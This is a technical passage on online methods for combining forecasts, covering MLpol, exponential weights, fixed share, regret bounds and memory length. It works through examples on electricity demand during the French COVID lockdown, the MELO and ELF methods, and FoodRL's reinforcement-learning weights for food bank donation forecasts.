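Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, proposed a rule that has no learning rate for the user to set. Later papers call it MLpol. It keeps a running regret for each forecaster,

R_{t,i} = R_{t−1,i} + (ℓ̂_t − ℓ_{t,i})

where ℓ̂_t is the weighted average of the forecasters' losses in week t. A positive regret means that the utility would have done better by relying on forecaster i from the start. Each weight is the forecaster's share of the positive regrets:

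w_{t+1,i} = max(R_{t,i}, 0) / Σ_j max(R_{t,j}, 0)

If no regret is positive, the weights are equal. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) use this simple form in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* and call it parameter-free. The original version also multiplies each regret by the forecaster's learning rate, 1/(1 + V_i), where V_i is the sum of (ℓ̂_t − ℓ_{t,i})² over past weeks. The rule computes V_i itself, but the losses must first be scaled to between 0 and 1.

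In the example, the weights start equal and the average loss in the first week is 3. A's regret becomes +1 and B's −1, so A gets all the weight. From then on A's regret stays at 1, because the combined forecast is A's forecast. B's regret falls by 2 each quiet week and reaches −199 after 100 weeks. After the break it rises by 6 a week, and in the 34th week it reaches +5, which gives B 5/6 of the weight. If the break comes after 10 quiet weeks instead of 100, the switch takes 4 weeks. Both delays are the same as for exponential weights. With the original learning rates, B gets only 0.19 of the weight after 34 weeks and all of it a week later.

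With MLpol, the utility therefore does not have to choose a learning rate, but the method still counts every past week equally. It needs a sliding window, or members that adapt at different speeds, to follow a break quickly.

### Crediting forecasters for what they add

All these rules score each forecaster separately, so they don't account for errors that cancel. If forecaster A is always 2 GWh too high and B is always 4 GWh too low, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give a perfect forecast. Exponential weighting would instead put nearly all the weight on A, and the combined forecast would be almost 2 GWh too high.

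The gradient trick corrects this by replacing each forecaster's loss with the slope of the combined loss with respect to that forecaster's weight. For squared error this is 2(ŷ − y)ŷ_i, the same slope that Gradient Descent Weighting uses. When the combined forecast is too high, the members with the lowest forecasts gain weight, regardless of their own errors. MLpol then adds 2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − ŷ_i) to forecaster i's regret each week.

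MLpol starts from equal weights, and its combined errors in the first five weeks are −1, 2, −2.5, 0.38 and −0.02 GWh. By the fifth week A's weight is 0.663, very near the ideal. The early swings show that MLpol can be erratic after only a few outcomes.

### The rules side by side

The table shows each rule applied to 100 quiet weeks followed by 34 weeks after the break. Both forecasters again err in the same direction. The loss is absolute error in every row except the inverse-squared-error row.

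| Rule | A's weight after 100 quiet weeks | Weeks until B leads, after 10 quiet weeks | Weeks until B leads, after 100 quiet weeks | Total error over 134 weeks (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | never | never | 504 |
| Inverse squared error, 10-week window | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 376 |
| Exponential weights, η = 0.2 | 1.00 | 4 | 34 | 506 |
| The same with forgetting factor 0.8 | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 342 |
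| Fixed share, η = 0.2, 5% share | 0.93 | 2 | 3 | 342 |
| MLpol, simple form | 1.00 | 4 | 34 | 507 |

Using A throughout would give a total of 506 GWh, and using B throughout would give 502 GWh. Someone who knew when the break would come and switched then would have a total of 302 GWh.

The period ends just as B catches up, when exponential weights and MLpol look worst. In the 100 quiet weeks alone, those two had the lowest total errors, 204 and 201 GWh, compared with 218 for fixed share, 227 for forgetting and 241 for the sliding window. Fixed share's total error was 14 GWh higher than that of exponential weights over the two quiet years, but 178 GWh lower in the eight months after the break. A longer quiet period would favour fixed share even more. Over twenty quiet years, its total error would be about 150 GWh higher, but exponential weights would then need more than six years after the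 break to shift to B, and would miss by about 6 GWh more than B in nearly every week until then.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Researchers who study these rules usually prove bounds on regret, the loss of the method minus the loss of a benchmark chosen in hindsight. The bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chose to do the most harm. For exponential weights the benchmark is the best single forecaster. If losses lie between 0 and M, then after T weeks with N forecasters

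regret ≤ ln N / η + ηM²T/8

The proof tracks one number:

1. Give each forecaster the score e^{−ηL_i}, where L_i is its total loss so far, and let S be the sum of the scores. At the start S = N. A forecaster's weight is its score divided by S.
2. After T weeks, S is at least as large as any one score, including the best forecaster's. So S ≥ e^{−ηL_best}.
3. Each week multiplies S by Σ w_i e^{−ηℓ_i}. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies ADWIN, shows that this factor is at most e^{−ηℓ̂ + η²M²/8}, where ℓ̂ is the weighted average loss for the week.
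4. Multiplying the factors for all T weeks gives S ≤ N e^{−ηL̂ + η²M²T/8}, where L̂ is the total of the weekly averages.
5. Both limits on S hold at once. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L̂ − L_best ≤ ln N / η + ηM²T/8.

Large combined losses would shrink S a great deal, but S can't fall below the best forecaster's score. For absolute or squared error, the combined forecast's loss is never more than the weighted average of the individual losses, so the bound also applies to it.

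The term ln N / η arises because the best forecaster is unknown at the start, and ηM²T/8 arises from reacting to single weeks. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T) / M, and the bound is then M√(T ln N / 2). For the example, with M = 9, this is 61 GWh over 134 weeks, or 0.46 a week. With 100 forecasters instead of two it would be 158 GWh, so a large pool adds fairly little to the bound. The utility has to know T and M in advance to choose this η. Pfitzner and colleagues avoided that with a rate that adjusts itself, which less than doubles the bound.

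In the example, exponential weights had a regret of only 4 GWh against B, the best single forecaster over the whole period, even though the combined forecast missed by about 9 GWh for more than 30 weeks while B missed by 3 GWh. Low regret against a single forecaster means little when no single forecaster does well throughout the period.

The benchmark for fixed share is stricter. It is the best sequence of forecasters with a limited number of switches, here A for 100 weeks and then B. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, proved a bound that, for a sequence with m switches, adds two terms to the one above:

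(m/η) ln(N/α) + ((T − 1 − m)/η) ln(1/(1 − α))

Each switch can add up to ln(N/α)/η to the ensemble's loss, because the new best forecaster may have to recover from a weight of α/N. With η = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this maximum is 18 GWh. Each week without a switch adds 0.26 GWh, because the sharing step takes weight from the leader.

Even with ideal settings, the bound for the example is 199 GWh above the best sequence, while fixed share was only 40 GWh above it. Exponential weights, which have no such guarantee and failed to follow the break, were 204 GWh above the best sequence and so nearly met the bound. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful over 134 weeks, but it becomes useful for long series because the allowed excess per week shrinks as T grows.

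The bounds are much tighter for squared error if errors are bounded, because its curvature makes the term ηM²T/8 unnecessary when η is small enough. If no forecast misses by more than 9 GWh, η = 1/162 is small enough, and the regret of exponential weights against the best of two forecasters is at most 162 × ln 2 = 112 squared GWh, however long the series is. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) shows that, with K forecasters and m switches, the regret of fixed share is of order √(Tm log(KT)) for bounded losses in general and of order m log(KT) for losses with this curvature.

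For MLpol, Gaillard and colleagues proved that with losses between 0 and 1 the regret against forecaster i is at most

√(N (1 + ln(1 + T)) (1 + V_i))

The bound is small when the forecaster's weekly losses stay close to the combination's, because V_i is then small. But it grows with √N, whereas the bound for exponential weights grows with √(ln N), so MLpol's guarantee is weaker for a large pool. Gaillard and colleagues call this dependence on N poor, but describe the analysis as simpler and more elegant than that of ML-Prod, a multiplicative rule in the same paper that removes most of the dependence.

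With a forgetting factor, the natural measure is discounted regret, which multiplies a difference in loss from k weeks ago by λ^k, with λ below one. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) credits the idea to Freund and Hsu in 2008. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) proves that discounted regret is a weighted average of ordinary regrets over recent stretches. With λ = 0.8, the regret over the last week gets a weight of 20%, over the last two weeks 16%, over the last three 12.8%, and so on. A rule that does well over every recent stretch therefore has low discounted regret for any λ. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove a guarantee of this kind for fixed share, bounding its regret over any stretch of a chosen length.

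All of these guarantees depend on the learning rate. Wu and colleagues tested exponential weights with forgetting on artificial forecasts and outcomes chosen to make the method perform as badly as possible. At a learning rate of 0.5, the discounted regret stayed below ln K/η in every test, where K is the number of forecasters and η is the learning rate. At a rate of 2, it exceeded that limit when the forgetting factor was 0.9 or higher. At a rate of 10, it reached 4.4, while the limit was 0.16.

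### What they do not guarantee

A regret bound does not guarantee accuracy when every forecaster is wrong. If the break left A missing by 39 GWh and B by 33, always in the same direction, the difference between them would still be 6 GWh. Exponential weights, fixed share and MLpol would assign the same weights as before and have the same regret, even though the forecasts would be useless. Pfitzner and colleagues note more generally that the loss of the combination can be arbitrarily high when all the forecasters may have large losses.

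*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) analyzes fixed share applied to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a given probability. It divides the total shortfall into the regret from combining and the error that remains because no member of the pool comes close to the ideal forecaster. Better weights can reduce only the regret, so Wang, Goude and Yao add members that can correct an error shared by all the others.

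### Results on real data

Pfitzner and colleagues combined 11 forecasters of temperature at 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The forecasters were three weather models, a statistically corrected version of each, and five quantiles of a corrected set of simulations. The quantiles Q10 and Q30 are deliberately cold, since only 10% and 30% of outcomes should fall below them. The table gives the RMSE in °C.

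| Rule | Ordinary loss | With the gradient trick |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Bernstein online aggregation | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| MLpol | 1.38 | 1.24 |

Bernstein online aggregation resembles exponential weights but sets a separate learning rate for each forecaster and penalises those whose losses vary a lot relative to the average. Equal weights had an RMSE of 1.41, compared with 1.37 for the best single forecaster in hindsight, 1.31 for the National Blend method and 1.23 for the best fixed combination in hindsight.

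The ordinary version of MLpol was slightly worse than the best single forecaster, but with the gradient trick it tied for best. The differences between rules that used the trick were almost never statistically significant. Pfitzner and colleagues were surprised that exponential weights beat MLpol on ordinary losses, because MLpol has the theoretical bound better suited to weather. They advise testing the rules instead of comparing their bounds.

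Other comparisons also find little difference between rules but a larger effect from the settings. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) applied several rules to the same forecasts in 36 benchmark cases. Compared with an unchanged base model, exponential weights reduced the mean squared error by about 13.4% and Bernstein aggregation by 13.3%. Fixed share reduced it by 13.5% with α set to one divided by the number of forecasts, but by only 12.0% with α fixed at 0.01. In a long series, an α of 0.01 allows for dozens of switches that may never happen.

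*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which forecasts how many hard drives will fail, found fixed share more robust to its setting. Each forecaster gives a probability to every possible count and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual count. Every share of at least 1/T beat the best single forecaster, by 394 to 420 log units on quarterly forecasts and 518 to 527 on yearly ones. Part of that margin probably comes from mixing probabilities, because a single forecaster scores very badly whenever it gives the actual count almost no chance.

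Tracking the best forecaster doesn't help if the ranking never changes. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) combined eight simple forecasters, such as the last value and the same time last week, on four real series. It divided each series into four equal segments, and on every series one forecaster was best in all four. None of the adaptive rules, including fixed share with α = 0.02, beat that forecaster on any series. Before choosing a rule, a utility can check whether its best forecaster changes by computing which one was best in each past quarter.

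The French data also include a case in which the ranking did change but the weights did not adjust. For about ten days one December, every forecaster except Q10 and Q30 was too warm at Chamonix, in the Alps. Those two had been poor on average for so long that exponential weights, Bernstein aggregation and MLpol all kept their weights near zero. The cold spell ended long before Q10 and Q30 could make up their accumulated losses, just as B needs 34 weeks after a long quiet time. Computing the weights from only the last 500 days did not help, because ten days are 2% of that window. Pfitzner and colleagues suggest trying rules that track the best sequence of forecasters, such as Herbster and Warmuth's fixed share. With the settings in the example above, fixed share would have needed about three days to respond, but its learning rate and share would have to suit temperature errors, and the weights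 would be noisier on all the other days.

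## Setting the memory length and correcting shared errors

At Chamonix, weights based on 500 days of errors adapted far too slowly to a ten-day cold spell, but weights based on ten days would have been erratic for the rest of the year. An ensemble's operator has to choose a memory length before knowing how often the process will change.

### What a longer memory gains and loses

Suppose the utility forecasts demand with a running average in which each week counts γ times as much as the week after it, so that the memory length h is 1/(1 − γ) weeks. With the noise variance of 100 from the earlier examples, the average has an estimation variance of 100/(2h − 1), which is 11.1 for a memory of 5 weeks and 1.0 for a memory of 50 weeks, so the longer memory gives a steadier average. But when the factory closes and demand drops by 30 GWh, the average is still 30γ^k GWh too high after k weeks at the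 new level. After ten weeks, this bias is 3.2 GWh with the 5-week memory and 24.5 GWh with the 50-week one.

The table gives the total squared error from both sources over ten years (520 weeks) with one closure. It leaves out the noise in demand, which is the same for every memory length.

| Memory length (weeks) | Forgetting factor | From estimation variance | From the closure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
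| 5 | 0.80 | 5,778 | 2,500 | 8,278 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 3,467 | 3,840 | 7,307 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1,333 | 9,231 | 10,564 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 525 | 22,727 | 23,252 |

An 8-week memory is best here. If the factory had stayed open, the 50-week memory would have had the lowest total by far. With four changes of this size in the ten years instead of one, the best memory would be about 4 weeks.

### The bound on memory length

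Wang, Goude and Yao proved a bound with the same two opposing parts for a more general problem. A regression combines M forecasts into one:

ŷ = w_1 ŷ_1 + … + w_M ŷ_M + b

The number b is an intercept, a constant that the regression adds to every forecast. The coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one. Each period, the regression picks the coefficients that would have given the smallest sum of past squared errors, with each error counting γ times as much as the one after it. The bound compares this regression with any sequence of coefficients chosen in hindsight:

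loss of the regression ≤ loss of the hindsight sequence + C₁dT/h + C₂hP + smaller terms

T is the number of forecasts, and d is the number of coefficients, which is 8 for seven forecasters and an intercept. P is the path length, the sum of the distances that the hindsight coefficients move from one period to the next. If only the intercept changes, P is 30 whether it falls by 30 in one week or by 1 in each of 30 weeks, so the bound covers both sudden and incremental drift. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on how large the forecasts, outcomes and coefficients can get.

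The term C₁dT/h falls as the memory gets longer, because the regression then estimates its coefficients from more data. The term C₂hP grows with the memory, because old data hold the coefficients back. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

h* = √(C₁dT / (C₂P))

Four times as much movement therefore halves the best memory and doubles the sum of the two terms. An ensemble with 31 forecasters instead of 7 has four times as many coefficients, so its best memory is twice as long. If the ideal coefficients never move, P is zero and the longest available memory is best.

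Other methods face the same trade-off. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) proves that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of √(dTP), for a closely related measure of movement. The paper also gives a simple case in which never forgetting fails. The outcome is −1 in the first half of the series and +1 in the second, and the forecast is roughly the average of all past outcomes. This average returns to zero only at the end of the series, so its mean squared error in the second half is about 2, twice that of always forecasting zero.

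The utility can't compute h* in advance because P depends on changes that haven't happened yet. Instead, it can run several memory lengths at once and weight them by their results. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, a 2026 paper on regression under drift, shows that a two-layer ensemble of this kind reaches the √(dTP) rate.

### Errors that every forecaster shares

A good memory length helps little if all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction. After the factory closes, the utility's models might forecast 98, 100 and 103 GWh for a week in which demand is 70. Any weighted average of these lies between 98 and 103, so its error is at least 28 GWh.

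A regression with an intercept can produce a forecast outside that range. The three forecasts average about 100, and an intercept of −30 brings this down to 70. Coefficients that sum to 0.7 would do the same, but the two corrections differ in other weeks. If the models forecast 120 GWh for a cold week, subtracting 30 gives 90 and multiplying by 0.7 gives 84. Subtracting is right if the factory used the same amount of power all year, whereas multiplying would be right if every customer had cut consumption by 30%. The regression can distinguish these cases only after it has data from both cold and mild weeks since the change.

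The correction also takes time. A regression that adjusts only its intercept, with a 5-week memory, has removed 6 GWh of the 30 GWh error after one week, 18 after four and 25 after eight. If the factory then reopens, the next forecast is 25 GWh too low.

Even in a stable process, estimating the coefficients multiplies the noise part of the expected squared error by roughly 1 + d/(2h − 1). With eight coefficients, the increase is about 20% for a memory of 20 periods and 0.4% for a memory of 1,000. A utility that always used the fast correction would therefore have worse forecasts in quiet years.

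### The French lockdown and a deliberately low forecaster

In March 2020, lockdowns caused a shared error of this kind across Europe. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied it at the French electricity company EDF. EDF's main forecasting tool is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs. Its error is normally about 1%, but it rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and all the models forecast too much demand at the start.

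The researchers tried several ways to update the GAM. One was a regression with a forgetting factor chosen on the last year of training data. Another was a Kalman filter, which adjusts the coefficients after each outcome by an amount that depends on how much the model allows them to change. In one version of the filter, they included the date of the lockdown so that the coefficients could change quickly from that day. They also used MLpol, the rule that weights forecasters by their positive regrets, to combine the forecasts. The table gives the RMSE for half-hourly demand in megawatts (MW).

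| Forecast | Sept 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, not updated | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Regression with forgetting | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
| Kalman filter told the date | not used | 1,902 | 854 |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
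| Combination with the Saturday model | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

The forgetting factor that suited a quiet year made the model adapt too slowly to the lockdown, reducing the GAM's error by only 15% in the first month. Without the Saturday model, the combination was less accurate than the best Kalman filter because its members still mostly erred in the same direction.

The Saturday model had the largest error of any forecaster in the first month, yet adding it cut the combined error from 2,014 to 1,636 MW, because its forecasts were too low while the others' forecasts were too high. Once the other forecasters had adapted, the Saturday model no longer helped.

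Obst and colleagues added this model because daily demand patterns in lockdown looked like those of a Saturday. But they could see this only because the lockdown had already happened, and a utility can't prepare a forecaster with the right bias for every possible event. They also tried a method that used data available at the time. Italy had locked down a week before France, and applying the change in the Italian model's coefficients to the French model cut the RMSE over the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 MW.

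### MELO step by step

Wang, Goude and Yao built a method called MELO that corrects a shared error without anyone choosing a biased forecaster. For their test on French electricity demand, it worked as follows each day:

1. Collect the forecasts of seven models, the raw forecasts.
2. Feed them into 16 regressions of the kind described above, each with an intercept. Fifteen have memory lengths spaced evenly on a ratio scale from 20 to 5,000 days, and the last never forgets.
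3. Put the 16 corrected forecasts and the 7 raw ones into a single pool of 23.
4. Combine the pool with MLpol, using the gradient trick.
5. When the outcome arrives, update the 16 regressions and the MLpol weights.

MLpol's weights still sum to one, so the final forecast lies within the range of the 23 forecasts. But that range now includes forecasts adjusted for the shared error. The raw forecasts stay in the pool so that MELO can use them when a correction would only add noise.

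Each memory length is about 1.5 times the one before it, so if the best memory is between 20 and 5,000 days, one of the fifteen lengths is within about 22% of it. At that distance, the two main terms of the bound are together only 2% larger than at the best memory. At ten times the best memory, they would be about five times as large.

The method doesn't retrain the seven models. Its updates are simple matrix calculations, and the 746-day test ran in under 10 seconds on a desktop computer.

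### The test on French demand

The seven forecasters were yesterday's demand, a linear regression, a GAM, two sets of decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM) and two neural networks. Wang and colleagues trained the last six on 2012–2018 and left them unchanged. They tested forecasts of average daily demand over 746 days, from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. TabICL, in the last two rows of the table, is a pretrained model for tabular data that makes each forecast from past examples. The researchers gave it all the data up to the previous day. The table gives the RMSE in MW.

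| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | All 746 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, the best single forecaster overall | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| Plain reweighting (MLpol on 7 raw forecasts) | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| MLpol on the 16 regressions only | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| TabICL | 670 | 2,944 | 687 | 1,036 |
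| TabICL with a lockdown-policy input | 668 | 1,133 | 700 | 723 |

Plain reweighting was better than the GAM in every period, but during lockdown its error was still more than three times as large as before lockdown. MELO cut the lockdown error by a further 56% and the overall error by 35%. Resampling the test data in two-week blocks gave a 95% interval of 186 to 528 MW for MELO's overall improvement over plain reweighting.

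Lockdown days made up 7.5% of the test period but accounted for about 63% of MELO's reduction in total squared error. Before the lockdown, MELO's RMSE was about 10% lower than that of plain reweighting.

The ranking of the seven forecasters also changed. The GAM was the best overall, but yesterday's demand went from the least accurate before lockdown, with an RMSE of 3,919 MW, to the most accurate during it, at 2,626 MW. When lockdown began, MLpol's weight on yesterday's demand rose from 0.5% to 10%, while its total weight on the six trained forecasters fell from 41% to 2%. The 16 regressions held the remaining 88% during lockdown, and half of that went to regressions with memories under 100 days.

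This switch was much faster than the one in the worked example, where MLpol needed 34 weeks. One reason is that MLpol's regrets here depend on squared error. With plain reweighting, the average squared error was nearly 13 times as high during lockdown as before it, so a few days of lockdown could outweigh months of earlier data.

The two TabICL rows compare MELO with giving a model the missing input, in this case an Oxford University index of how strict government responses to the pandemic were. The index cut TabICL's lockdown error from 2,944 to 1,133 MW. MELO received no information about the lockdown and did about as well as TabICL with the index in that period, with no statistically significant difference between them. Over all 746 days, MELO's lead was significant.

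Adding the forecasts of TabICL with the index to the seven raw forecasts reduced the error of plain reweighting from 1,004 to 669 MW, almost as low as MELO's 656 MW. So reweighting also works well if one member has the right input. MELO is most useful when that input is unknown or can't be obtained in time. Adding the same TabICL forecasts to both MELO's regressions and its final pool reduced its error further, to 602 MW.

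### The best memory in each period

The researchers also scored each regression separately. The first three rows of the table below show the best memory lengths for the lockdown, the period before it and the period after it.

| Stated memory length | RMSE before lockdown | RMSE in lockdown | RMSE after lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 days | 711 | 999 | 659 |
| 1,030 days | 656 | 1,204 | 580 |
| 3,370 days | 663 | 1,368 | 574 |
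| No forgetting | 737 | 3,212 | 879 |

The 44-day memory was 17% better than the 1,030-day memory in lockdown, but 8% worse before it and 14% worse after it. Across all 746 days, MELO had an RMSE of 656 MW, compared with 688 MW for the best single regression. Even switching to the best regression at the start of each period, with hindsight, would have given 663 MW. MELO could do better because it also used the raw forecasts.

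These memory lengths aren't literal numbers of days. The regressions started learning in January 2019, so they had 441 days of data when the lockdown began. With a stated memory of 3,370 days, the oldest of those days still counted 88% as much as the newest. That is nearly the same as no forgetting, yet the lockdown error was 1,368 MW with this memory and 3,212 MW with no forgetting.

Most of the gap must come from another part of the method. After each day, MELO slightly raises its estimate of the coefficients' uncertainty, which makes the next update larger. The regression that never forgets doesn't do this. Wang and colleagues tuned the size of this increase on data from 2018 and describe the memory lengths as nominal. A utility should read them as a ranking from fast to slow and choose its own range by testing on its own data.

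Three Kalman filters that estimate their own speed of adaptation were a little less accurate than MELO. When Wang and colleagues combined each kind with the seven raw forecasts in the same way, the overall errors were 681, 709 and 723 MW. All three differences from MELO were significant over the whole test, but not during the lockdown.

### How far the result carries over

The main test covers one country and one crisis. In the 2018 data that Wang and colleagues used for tuning, when nothing comparable happened, MELO's error was 4% lower than plain reweighting's (677 against 705 MW). That 4% is a better guide to an ordinary year than the 35% from the main test.

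All the methods also used the actual temperature of the day they were forecasting. A utility would have only a temperature forecast, which would add error to most of the models. This would probably reduce MELO's relative advantage in quiet periods, but the lockdown error was so large that the added error would hardly matter.

Leaving the seven forecasters unchanged after 2018 probably made the correction look more valuable, since some of the error it corrected came from the forecasters being two years out of date. TabICL received new data every day but still did worse than plain reweighting during lockdown, with an error of 2,944 MW. However, it learned from the whole history, of which 56 days are a small part, and a model trained mainly on recent weeks might have done better.

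When the forecasters already adapt, combining them adds less. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes a contest to forecast electricity demand after the first lockdowns. The entrants ran seven adaptive versions of each of four kinds of model and combined all 28 with MLpol. The combination had an MAE of 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single version. For two of the four kinds, combining only the seven versions of that kind was slightly worse than using the best of them.

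Wang and colleagues also tested MELO on two industrial datasets, one of weather-station temperatures and one of food-delivery times. MELO was better than plain reweighting by only 0.30% and 0.24%. The forecasters' errors had average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 in these datasets, compared with 0.43 in the French data. The researchers conclude that large gains require both a changing process and forecasters with different errors. They suggest checking the correlation before using the method, and expecting little improvement if it is above 0.95.

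Their own results cast doubt on the second condition. They repeated the French test with every subset of the seven forecasters. MELO's advantage over plain reweighting was largest, 568 MW on average, when the pool held one forecaster, so there were no differences between forecasters to exploit. With two, MELO's lockdown error was typically about 1,150 MW, nearly as low as with all seven.

An intercept can correct a bias even if every forecaster has exactly the same error, as after the factory closure. A more likely reason for the tiny gains on the industrial data is that the shared errors there were mostly noise, with no lasting bias to correct. A high correlation doesn't show whether shared errors are bias or noise, but the utility can check by averaging the combined forecast's errors over recent weeks. If the average is far from zero, an intercept would help.

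The speed of correction also depends on how often outcomes arrive. The French method had a new outcome every day, so it had 56 during the lockdown. The utility with weekly forecasts would have had 8, and with a two-week horizon it would have seen the first of them a week later. The lockdown would have been over by the time a 5-week memory had corrected most of the error. Such a utility could correct its error sooner by forecasting daily demand and adding up the results for the week.

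### Correcting a pretrained forecaster

Pretrained models can have lasting errors on a particular series because they have never trained on it. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, correct these errors by adding a second forecaster instead of an intercept. Their method, which the published version calls ELF, leaves the pretrained model unchanged. It fits a small linear model to the series as data arrive and combines the two forecasts:

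ŷ = w × (pretrained forecast) + (1 − w) × (linear forecast)

Every 200 time steps, ELF refits the linear model and updates w. It computes two versions of w with exponential weights. The slow version uses all past losses, while the fast one uses only those from the last five updates, which cover 1,000 steps, or about six weeks of hourly data. Exponential weights also determine how much each version counts, based on how well it would have combined the forecasts so far.

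Lee and colleagues tested ELF with five pretrained models on nine datasets and three horizons. ELF reduced the error in all 129 cases they reported. The reductions ranged from 0.1% to more than 50% and were usually smallest for TTM, which was generally the most accurate model without ELF. On one road-traffic series, TTM had learned the daily cycle but missed the weekend drop in traffic, which the linear model had learned from the series itself.

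The next table compares ways of setting w. The numbers are average errors over the pretrained models, relative to a simple seasonal forecast, so lower is better.

| Dataset and horizon | Both versions of w | Slow only | Fast only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature, 96 hours | 1.064 | 1.066 | 1.066 | 1.070 |
| Electricity use, 30 hours | 0.892 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
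| Weather, 336 steps | 1.537 | 1.542 | 1.537 | 1.763 |

The memory length of the weights made very little difference on these datasets, and neither version was best on all of them. Equal weights were 15% worse on the weather data. Much of that gap probably comes from one pretrained model, TimesFM, which had an error of 3.08 there, compared with 1.58 to 2.10 for the other four.

The researchers also compared ELF with retraining TTM at every update on four series of transformer data. Retraining took 912 seconds per update on two processors, while ELF took 0.38 seconds. The average error was 1.746 with retraining and 1.673 with ELF. The unchanged model averaged about 1.704 on the same series, so retraining made it worse, even though two thirds of each training set was a random sample of all the data seen until then.

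ELF's final forecast is a weighted average of two forecasts, so it can't correct an error that both of them make. It partly avoids this problem because its linear model, like ShifTS, forecasts relative to a recent mean, in its case the mean of the last 520 values. After a drop in demand, the linear forecast has no lasting bias once all 520 values, about three weeks of hourly data, come from after the drop. Until then, both forecasts can be too high, and MELO's intercept could correct the error they share.

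## Forecasting through disasters

The French lockdown lasted 56 days, which gave daily corrections time to catch up, but a hurricane can pass before a forecaster has seen any outcome from it. Food banks, which collect surplus food and give it to people who can't afford enough, are badly exposed to this problem. More than 70% of the food they distribute comes from donations, according to Sharmile, Nuamah and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and optimizing the fair allocation of donations*, and the donations vary a lot from month to month.

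In *FoodRL*, Sharma, Davis and colleagues (2025) combined donation forecasts for two American food banks. One serves 34 counties in North Carolina, where hurricanes are common, and the other serves the Los Angeles area, which has wildfires, mudslides and earthquakes. FoodRL sets the weight of each forecast by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

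### The pool of forecasts

The data are monthly totals of food donated to two food banks, covering 2007–2020 for the eastern one and 2014–2019 for the western one. The eastern food bank received between 4 million and just over 8 million pounds a month, and the western one between 1.4 million and 3 million.

An earlier study by the same team produced the forecasts and found that no single model was best throughout. The pool contains seven kinds of model: a moving average, a regression on past values (ARIMA), two versions of exponential smoothing, two versions of a Bayesian model that separates trend from season, and a neural network. The team fitted each kind many times, using histories of different lengths and windows that either slid forward or kept growing. The eastern food bank had up to 252 forecasts for each month, or about 36 of each kind, and the western one had up to 105.

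Nearly all of these forecasts use only past donations. They differ in how quickly they adjust to a new level, but none of them uses information about the weather.

The eastern dataset has 131 months, and the last two years are for testing, which leaves about 107 months for learning up to 252 weights. FoodRL therefore first groups similar forecasts using k-means clustering, which assigns each forecaster to the nearest group centre, recomputes the centres and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then averages the forecasts in each group, so it needs only one weight per group. The researchers chose 40 groups for the east and 60 for the west. The western groups average fewer than two forecasts each, and FoodRL still had to learn 60 weights from about three years of data.

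### State, action and reward

Each month FoodRL goes through four steps:

1. It collects the state, which is the information available before the month begins. This includes statistics of past donations, such as their slope, mean and spread over the last 2, 4, 6 and 12 months. It also includes the forecast from each group and the weights used last month.
2. A small neural network turns the state into an action, which is a set of non-negative weights that sum to one.
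3. The weighted average of the group forecasts becomes the combined forecast.
4. When the donations are known, the reward is minus the percentage error. If the forecast was 5.5 million pounds and 5 million arrived, the reward is −10.

The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm changes the network in small steps to increase the total reward over the training months. The trained network, called the policy, stays fixed throughout the test.

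Reinforcement learning is designed for problems in which an action changes what happens next, but the choice of weights has no effect on how much food people donate. Once the month's donations are known, anyone can compute the error that any other set of weights would have produced, so the network does not need to learn by trial and error. Training it directly to minimize those errors would be simpler, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare FoodRL with this approach.

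The network is also large for the amount of data. With 40 groups, the forecasts and previous weights alone make 80 inputs. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the network has about 12,000 parameters, learned from about 107 months of data.

### The two-year test

The researchers compared FoodRL with equal weights, with reinforcement learning on the individual forecasts, and with weights that a genetic algorithm refitted every month. The genetic algorithm starts with random sets of weights and repeatedly recombines and alters those with the lowest absolute error over the last 24 months. The table gives the MAPE.

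| Method | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Best single kind of model | 12.30 | 13.72 |
| Equal weights | 11.43 | 13.61 |
| Weights fitted on the last 24 months | 11.35 | 14.15 |
| Reinforcement learning without groups | 11.90 | 15.02 |
| FoodRL | 9.77 | 13.19 |

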